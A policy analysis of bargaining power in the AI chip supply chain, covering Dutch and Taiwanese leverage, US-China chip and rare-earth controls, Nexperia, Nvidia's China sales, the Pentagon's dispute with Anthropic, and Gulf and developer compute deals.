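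The campaign has had limited success. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But negotiators included it in the text of the annual defence bill they released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Neither house had voted on the text by 9 December.

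So far, the resistance supports the study's conclusion. Even if Congress weakened or delayed the bill, Dutch leverage would be only one possible reason, since some American lawmakers have their own doubts about the bill. Evidence that members of Congress changed their votes because they feared losing EUV machines would be a good reason to revise the conclusion.

### Taiwan's "silicon shield"

Taiwan's supporters make the larger claim that its chip industry protects the island from war. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in Foreign Affairs in 2021. On this view, China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips its own economy needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan because American companies need the chips even more.

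The argument about China has weakened as US export controls have stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, but it has less to lose than it would if TSMC were making Huawei's accelerators. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than TSMC, and China's leaders might accept a severe economic loss to enforce it.

The argument about the United States has some force, but American support for Taiwan does not depend only on chips. In 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and far from indispensable, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a confrontation with China.

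TSMC's factories would also be unlikely to keep working through a war. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not run them because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers and customers. China therefore has little reason to invade to capture them. But if the factories stopped, the United States could not quickly restore its chip supply, even by winning the war.

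American officials can also respond to the dependence by moving production to the United States. In September 2025 Lutnick said he wanted half of the chips America needs to be made at home. He argued that the United States would find it harder to defend Taiwan if it had to get nearly all its chips from there. Taiwanese supporters of the silicon shield believe instead that America will defend the island because the chips come from there.

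### What Washington got from Taiwan

TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, bringing its planned total there to $165 billion. The plan included six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. A month later President Donald Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, which he reduced to 20% in August. He exempted semiconductors but threatened to tax them separately.

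In January 2026 the two governments agreed to limit the general tariff to 15%. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Lutnick said the $250 billion of investment included the $100 billion that TSMC had already promised, so no more than $150 billion was new.

The deal also rewards companies for building American factories. While a factory is under construction, its owner may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the special chip tariffs. Once it is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. If TSMC built a factory that could make 100,000 wafers a year, it could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers a year during construction and 150,000 afterwards. If the finished factory and its full import allowance supplied all of TSMC's American customers, 40% of their wafers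 would be made in the United States.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set a target of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, said in February that moving 40% of the island's chip capacity was impossible. She had already rejected Lutnick's proposal to split chip production equally between Taiwan and the United States.

Later that month the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed the original legal basis for the general rate. The ruling did not affect the threat of chip tariffs, which rests on a separate national-security law.

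Taiwan's government kept the newest technology at home. Officials said in late 2025 that they would let TSMC take abroad only processes two generations behind its best. TSMC's factory in Arizona met that standard because its 4-nanometre process was two generations behind the 2-nanometre process that the company was starting to use for mass production in Taiwan. Most of TSMC's research also remains in Taiwan.

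Washington also has influence over whom TSMC may serve, because American rules already determine much of what it may make for Chinese customers. This is why two US senators turned to the Trump administration in June. They asked it to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

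### What the Arizona plants can replace

TSMC's first Arizona factory began producing 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024. By October 2025 it was making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, but the dies still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, planned to start production at a new Arizona plant in 2028.

In January 2026 TSMC expected its second Arizona factory to start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre-class process, so on that schedule their first year of production depends on Taiwan. TSMC has said about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once all planned factories are complete. Most of the rest will still be in Taiwan.

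Limited packaging capacity could reduce the benefit further. Suppose Arizona could make 30% of the logic dies that American companies need but package only 10% of the accelerators. If Taiwan's production stopped, those companies would get only 10% of their normal supply of accelerators, and perhaps less if Arizona's factories ran short of chemicals or engineers from Taiwan.

Even a small domestic supply of chips would be valuable in an emergency, because the US government could reserve it for the military and the most important AI work. TSMC's Arizona plants may therefore reduce the harm of a cutoff by more than their share of production suggests. TSMC owns the plants and has the knowledge to run them, but Taiwan's government would find it much harder to stop their output than to stop exports from the island.

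### The two allies compared

| Premise | Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| The United States needs the input | Yes, to expand and maintain advanced chip production | Yes, for nearly all new accelerators |
| The United States cannot replace it in time | True for many years | True now, less so as Arizona adds factories and packaging |
| The government can withhold it | Legally yes, but it would have to cut off other allies too | Yes for exports from the island, much less so for Arizona's output |
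| A cutoff would hurt the United States more | Unlikely, because ASML would lose its American parts | Unlikely, because TSMC would lose its main customers |
| The ally can bear retaliation | Doubtful without European support | Very doubtful, because it relies on American weapons |

Taiwan could do more damage than the Netherlands in the short term. Existing ASML machines would keep making chips after a Dutch cutoff, but the supply of new accelerators would run out within months if TSMC stopped deliveries. A confrontation would be even riskier for Taiwan than for the Netherlands. North American customers provided about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and its most likely defender against China.

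Japan and South Korea are in a similar position. ORF Middle East notes that three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, while South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory. Yet both countries accepted 15% tariffs in 2025 and promised investments in the United States of $550 billion (Japan) and $350 billion (South Korea). Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure, and the MATCH Act could affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. Samsung and SK hynix need American permission to bring US equipment into their factories in China.

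American dependence on these allies limits what Washington can do to them, even when they make no threats. Trump exempted semiconductors from his general tariffs in April 2025, when a tax on Taiwanese chips would have raised costs for American companies. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres. However, this dependence does not protect Taiwan from measures that leave American chip buyers unharmed, such as pressure to build factories in Arizona.

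## The United States and China: chips against minerals

China bargains with the United States from a stronger position than the Netherlands or Taiwan does. It does not depend on American weapons, and it can withhold minerals and magnets that American factories would run short of within weeks. The United States can withhold advanced chips, the equipment that makes them and the software for designing them.

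### How soon each loss would hurt

| Input | Who can withhold it | When the loss would hurt | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading accelerators | United States | Gradually, because installed chips keep working | Beyond 2028 |
| Chipmaking equipment | United States and its allies | At once for new factories; within 12 to 18 months for existing ones without servicing | Mid-2030s for 7 nm immersion DUV, late 2030s for EUV |
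| Design software | United States | As licences expire and new designs need updates | Probably years for advanced chips |
| Gallium and germanium | China | When stocks run out, probably after some months | Probably a few years |
| Rare earths and magnets | China | Within weeks | Four to five years to build a mine at a known deposit, often longer for refining |

The entries for design software, gallium and germanium are the roughest. The entry for magnets is based on what happened after China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, and for magnets containing them, in April 2025. By May, its magnet exports had fallen to 1,238 tonnes, 74% less than a year earlier according to Chinese customs data, and Ford had stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week.

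China has the advantage in a short confrontation and the United States in a long one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a mineral cutoff the United States loses 6 units a month from the second month until replacements arrive after three years. After a chip cutoff, China loses nothing for six months, then 3 units a month for a decade. Six months in, the United States has lost 30 units and China none. China's total loss overtakes the American one only after more than six years. The US government faces elections every two years and would find it hard to wait that long.

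### Where the minerals are used

| Material | Use in chips and data centres |
|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, and chips that convert electrical power |
| Germanium | Optical fibre and parts of some transistors |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines |
| Neodymium, dysprosium, terbium | Magnets in the motors that position wafers, in hard drives and in cooling fans |
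| Graphite | Batteries for backup power |

An accelerator's logic die is mostly silicon, so a gallium shortage would affect the optical links between accelerators, and their power supply, before the accelerators themselves.

A Chinese ban on mineral exports to the United States also misses much of the AI supply chain, because TSMC uses its materials in Taiwan and ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands. The ban would directly hurt American toolmakers such as Lam Research, but to threaten the whole supply of accelerators, China has to control what companies in other countries do with its minerals.

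### Refineries, not ore

China's control of these minerals comes mainly from its refineries. China has 52% of the world's rare-earth reserves but does 90% of the processing, according to Akimitsu. For graphite, the shares are 32% and 93%. China also refines most of the world's cobalt, though it has only 1.3% of the reserves. Gallium has no deposits of its own and comes from alumina refineries.

Other countries could build refineries. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each produced gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Investors will not finance a new refinery until it has a supply of ore and committed buyers, and an established Chinese competitor can cut its prices until the new refinery fails. Chinese refiners have also had two decades to bring down their costs through experience.

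A government can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years.

China's controls have also raised prices abroad, making newcomers more competitive. S&P Global (2026) reported that in May 2026 an industry association put the price of non-Chinese rare earths at up to ten times the Chinese price. Experts in the same report warned that relaxing the controls could threaten Western projects, so China can gain from easing its controls as well as from tightening them.

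Chinese gallium looks much easier to replace than Chinese rare earths. American factories used only about 19 tonnes of gallium metal in 2024, by the US Geological Survey's estimate, so one medium-sized recovery plant could meet their direct needs. Companies have announced recovery projects in six countries since China introduced its controls in 2023, and none of these projects requires a new mine.

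There is no comparably quick way to replace rare-earth magnets. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, have about a tenth of the magnetic strength, and recyclers collect less than 5% of old rare-earth magnets. The supply of rare earths is less concentrated than that of gallium, but it has given China more bargaining power.

### From gallium licences to the rare-earth shock

| Date | United States | China |
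|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Had restricted advanced chips and equipment since October 2022 | Began requiring licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Extended its controls on chip technology | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announced tariffs on most of its trading partners | Required licences for seven rare earths and related magnets |
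| May to July 2025 | Stopped sales of design software to China, then allowed them again | Slowed magnet exports, then issued more licences |
| September and October 2025 | Extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and threatened a 100% tariff | Controlled five more rare earths and some foreign goods containing Chinese ones |

China's restrictions on gallium and germanium brought no visible relaxation of the chip controls. They sharply raised the price of gallium outside China, but the United States needed only small amounts, and banned minerals still reached it through other countries. Reuters found that American buyers imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months from December 2024, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined, and much of it was probably Chinese.

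China's rare-earth licences worked better. The two countries agreed to reduce tariffs in May 2025, but American officials complained that magnets were still not arriving. Washington then told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to stop selling chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China issued more magnet licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. China's magnet exports rose to 3,188 tonnes that month. Within a few weeks, each government had used its own restriction to get the other's removed. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the magnets to Washington's decision in July to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip.

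On 29 September the United States issued the "affiliates rule", which extended its export controls to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced a much broader set of controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value, and China would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. These rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule and, unlike the ban on exports to the United States, could have applied to TSMC and ASML.

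### The terms of the truce

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The table combines the terms given by EY (2025), Fortune (2025), TVB News (*White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal*, 2025) and Ganglani (*What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026).

| | United States | China |
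|---|---|---|
| Gave up | The affiliates rule and measures against Chinese shipping, both for a year; the 100% tariff threat; part of its existing tariffs | Its October controls, for a year; investigations of American chip companies |
| Promised | Further trade talks | General licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite; soybean purchases; action against fentanyl ingredients; shipments from the chipmaker Nexperia |
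| Kept | Its main controls on advanced chips and equipment | The licensing system of April 2025 and a ban on exports to American military users |

The truce largely returned both countries to where they had been in September, because several of the main concessions concerned measures less than five weeks old. China made a more substantial concession by also suspending its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. The American tariff cut became less valuable in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs.

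The two governments described China's promise about licences differently. In 2025 the White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed controls on critical minerals. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, it said only that China would address American concerns about shortages. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* interpreted this as tacit acceptance that the licensing system would stay. Controls remained tightest on specialised rare earths such as yttrium and scandium, which are used in chipmaking, according to Mining Weekly's *China agrees to address US concerns over rare earth shortages*.

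For China, licensing has advantages over a ban. Officials can release enough material to prevent factory closures but too little for foreign buyers to build up large stocks. Applications also identify the final users, so officials can learn which foreign factories depend on which materials.

### Where the truce stands

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, under an extension that China announced in November. China continues to suspend a 24% tariff on American goods but keeps a 10% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). It also continues to suspend measures against 11 American companies on one blacklist and 16 on another. After a September summit in Washington, the two governments proposed tariff cuts covering $60 billion of trade, but they have not completed that agreement.

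China separately extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, stressed that ordinary licensing requirements still apply.

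Both governments are still seeking an advantage. The American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The following week Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, and that China had delivered only a fraction of the non-soybean farm purchases it had promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said China now fulfils its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. Holding some back lets it respond if Washington becomes tougher.

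### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia shows that a government can gain control of a company without controlling its products. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion). The United States later blacklisted Wingtech, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too.

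On 30 September 2025, the day after the United States issued that rule, the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952 to restrict changes at Nexperia. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) alleged that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred technology and money to a foreign entity. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent management.

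But about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China (Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). China halted exports of the finished products on 4 October, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) dates the ban to 14 October, the day Nexperia disclosed it. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda had to close a factory in Mexico (AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*, 2025).

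China agreed at Busan to let the shipments resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The government called the suspension a constructive step after talks with China and acknowledged the US-China deal's role. Wingtech did not regain control because the court's measures remained in force.

Nexperia then split, with the Dutch headquarters keeping the wafer factories in Hamburg and Manchester and the Chinese unit keeping the packaging plants in China. The headquarters lost access to those plants, and the Chinese unit could no longer get the European wafers, so it turned to Chinese manufacturers. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) quoted the unit's top executive as saying that it reached mass production with the new wafers in less than 11 months. Yicai Global more cautiously described the output in July and August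 as "risk production", an early stage before a chipmaker has fully qualified a process. The unit expects its three main product lines to have entirely Chinese supply chains by the end of 2026.

The split has been expensive. In the first nine months of 2026, Wingtech's revenue fell 93% to 2.1 billion yuan, and it lost 623 million yuan, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). Part of the revenue decline presumably comes from Wingtech losing control of the foreign business rather than from lost sales in China.

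Nexperia's Dutch company is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, alleging that they built a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim and is seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in a Chinese court, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). In November the court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia began looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

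Dutch authorities could decide who ran Nexperia, but China controlled exports from the plants that finished most of the company's chips. China's advantage was also limited because those plants needed European wafers. Nexperia's Chinese unit recovered quickly, but many manufacturers already know how to make wafers for simple chips, so the recovery is weak evidence of how soon China could replace advanced chipmaking equipment.

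### Has China cancelled the American advantage?

One reading of these events is that China's minerals have cancelled the American advantage in chips. If so, Washington would have stopped adding important chip controls and begun to remove the main ones. The suspension of the affiliates rule and the January 2026 decision to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 both fit this prediction. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had secured an easing of the technology embargo while the United States had gained nothing strategically.

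But the minerals may not explain the H200 decision, because Nvidia was also lobbying for sales. The United States still blocks exports of its most advanced accelerators to China, and the Netherlands still blocks exports of EUV machines. The remote-access rule is even harder to reconcile with the minerals explanation, since Washington introduced it while China could still have reimposed its mineral restrictions. Chinese companies still have far less computing power than American ones.

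Others argue that China can use the minerals to win only temporary concessions. If they are right, deals should be short, the United States should add new controls once the immediate shortage eases, and the supply of minerals from elsewhere should grow. The two countries have extended the truce by one year and then by two months, and the United States has tightened chip controls during it. New gallium projects also fit this view, though most have not yet shown that they can produce at scale.

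Rare earths fit less well. The research firm BMI expects China's hold on them to "stay firmly in place" (The Northern Miner's *China's rare earths lead seen lasting post-summit*). China has also kept its licensing system, and Washington has stopped claiming that the system will disappear. That could be a lasting gain for China, even if every American concession expires.

The third reading is that mutual vulnerability now restrains both countries. It predicts that they will threaten large cutoffs but soon retreat, continue with smaller restrictions, and spend heavily on replacements. The retreats of June and October 2025 fit this well. So does China's response to the remote-access rule in November 2026. China condemned the rule and promised retaliation, but extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban five days after the rule took effect.

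Mutual vulnerability explains the past two years best, provided it means that both countries hold back their largest measures, not all of them. But if Western refineries succeed before China can make advanced chips in volume, the United States will have less reason to hold back, and the truce will look more like the temporary concession that the second reading describes. The West seems more likely to get there first with gallium, which should be easier to replace than EUV machines. The outcome for magnets is much less certain.

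What happens at the January deadlines will provide some evidence. A second extension, with the chip rule and the mineral licences both still in place, would be consistent with each country being vulnerable to the other. If China reimposed its October 2025 controls and Washington withdrew the remote-access rule to get them lifted, that would greatly strengthen the case that minerals can cancel the American chip advantage. If Washington instead kept the rule and accepted the mineral shortages, China's leverage would look weaker than it did in 2025.

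## Bargaining between governments and companies, and among companies

A state's power over a company that owns a scarce input depends on what each could do without the other. The US government can permit or forbid Nvidia's chip sales to China, but Nvidia decides what to design, and Chinese customers or their government decide whether to accept the chips.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The US controls of October 2022 covered an accelerator only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia's A800 kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the connection limit. Nvidia took the same approach with the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

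A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and made its main limit total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit was 4,800. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100, so it ran trained models well. In April 2025 the United States required licences for the H20 too, citing its memory and connection speeds, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use.

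Each time Nvidia redesigned a chip to reduce whatever property the current rule measured, it gained roughly a year of sales. But it took on the risk of making chips for a single country, and it could not stop officials from changing what the rule measured.

### Washington takes a share

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that US export controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei. In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would license sales of the H20 chip to China. The following month Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. President Donald Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

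The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for this payment was doubtful. The government found a better legal basis for collecting money on the H200, a much stronger chip that Trump agreed to license in December 2025. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to ship the chips to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The January 2026 licence policy also limited Nvidia's shipments to China to half the volume it sold to American customers.

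If a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100, Nvidia keeps $55 of its $70 profit after paying the government 15% of the price, and $45 after paying 25%. Either is better than no sale. A government that cared only about money could have demanded nearly all the profit, since Nvidia had no legal way to sell without a licence. But officials had their own reasons to want the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology.

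The 2026 memory shortage changed this calculation. Each H200 made for China uses memory that could go into a chip for a customer outside China, and Nvidia would not owe the 25% on that other sale.

### Beijing's veto

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the flaws, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. They treated the H200 similarly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington had meanwhile licensed a wider group of buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

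By August, Beijing was approving imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

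On 17 November Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Those in Hong Kong would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

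Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. The stockpile could explain it, since Nvidia had no need to send more chips to a warehouse, but so could politics. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations about his private life, one of which concerned the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the new rule on remote access a sign that the affair was influencing policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes export rules, but it said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of this one. Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan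 Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

For now, Beijing's refusals are the better explanation, because they kept sales low for months before Huang left. The American explanation will look stronger if Beijing releases the stored chips and Nvidia still doesn't ship more.

Through lobbying, Nvidia got the US government to go from banning the H20 to licensing a chip with more than six times its processing power for ten Chinese companies. The $2.4 billion was still only about 4% of Nvidia's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025. Huang told an interviewer in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", but by then the Chinese government was doing more than the American one to keep Nvidia out.

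### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Nvidia needed the government's permission for sales it wanted to make. In Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, the government was the one trying to buy, and Anthropic objected to some of the uses.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

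In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. The ultimatum also raised the prospect of the government using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

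In the end the government excluded the company instead of compelling it. The table shows the government's actions and the court rulings so far.

| Measure | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | A San Francisco judge blocked it in August |
| Ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The same judge blocked it |
| Designation as a "supply chain risk" under one law | The same judge struck it down |
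| A similar designation under a 2018 procurement law | An appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 in September |

The contractor ban was potentially the most dangerous of these measures. It applied even to business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which are defence contractors, so the ban, read literally, could have cut off its access to their chips. The Pentagon's own $200 million contract gave it little leverage, since it was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion by the end of March. The Pentagon would have had far more leverage if it controlled other companies' business with Anthropic.

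The judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that she accepted the Pentagon's right to choose its own AI supplier but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

The appeals court was ruling on a different law, and its majority worried instead about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April the same three judges had weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to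 block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Both sides have a serious argument about who should decide. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that can switch off a service or refuse a use has leverage over the user, whatever its motives. Anthropic replies that its models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In its petition for a rehearing, it says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The department could have met AFPI's concern by buying from another supplier, so that concern justifies ending the contract much better than it justifies punishing Anthropic's other customers.

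By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was about six months after the removal order of 6 March and a week past its 180-day deadline. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the speed of the change suggests that a frontier model is far easier to replace than the machines used to make its chips, at least when several developers are at a similar level. Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

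So far neither party has changed the other's decision. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and the Pentagon removed Claude without getting the terms it wanted. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

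### What the Gulf states bought

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy for data centres but make no advanced chips, so they have tried to buy access to them. The Emirati company G42 made an early concession by removing Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

Larger deals followed a change in American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and Trump visited the Gulf the same week. The table lists the main terms that the governments announced or news organisations reported.

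| | Offered by the Gulf state | Offered by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Investment in American data centres at least as large as those at home; tighter security rules | Up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion of investment in the United States | Chips for the state-owned company Humain, starting with 18,000 |

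These agreements were frameworks and did not themselves deliver any chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Under the framework, G42 would have received 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the annual 500,000. By approving chips in batches, the US government can check how a buyer uses one batch before approving the next, and can keep asking for the promised investment. The Gulf states can also withhold investment if the chips do not arrive.

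The November 2026 rule on remote access shows how much control the buyers gave up. It restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes both Gulf states. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. A single large data hall could exceed it many times over.

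The rule still applies after the chips are sold, so the Gulf states can use American chips but cannot freely choose every customer. If an Emirati owner first rents its chips to a local bank and later offers them to a Chinese developer, the change of use can itself require a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

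Their best argument for better terms is that they might buy from China instead. That threat has become less believable now that Huawei is keeping its AI chips for customers in China. Their power plants and capital give them more leverage, particularly while American developers wait years for grid connections.

### How AI developers bargain for compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, often from companies that also compete with them. Three deals show how they pay.

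| Deal | Supplier provides | Developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Microsoft and Nvidia, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion of investment | A promise to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft |
| OpenAI with AMD, October 2025 | The right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | A commitment to use six gigawatts of AMD's chips |
| Anthropic with xAI, 2026 | Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 | Up to $15 billion a year |

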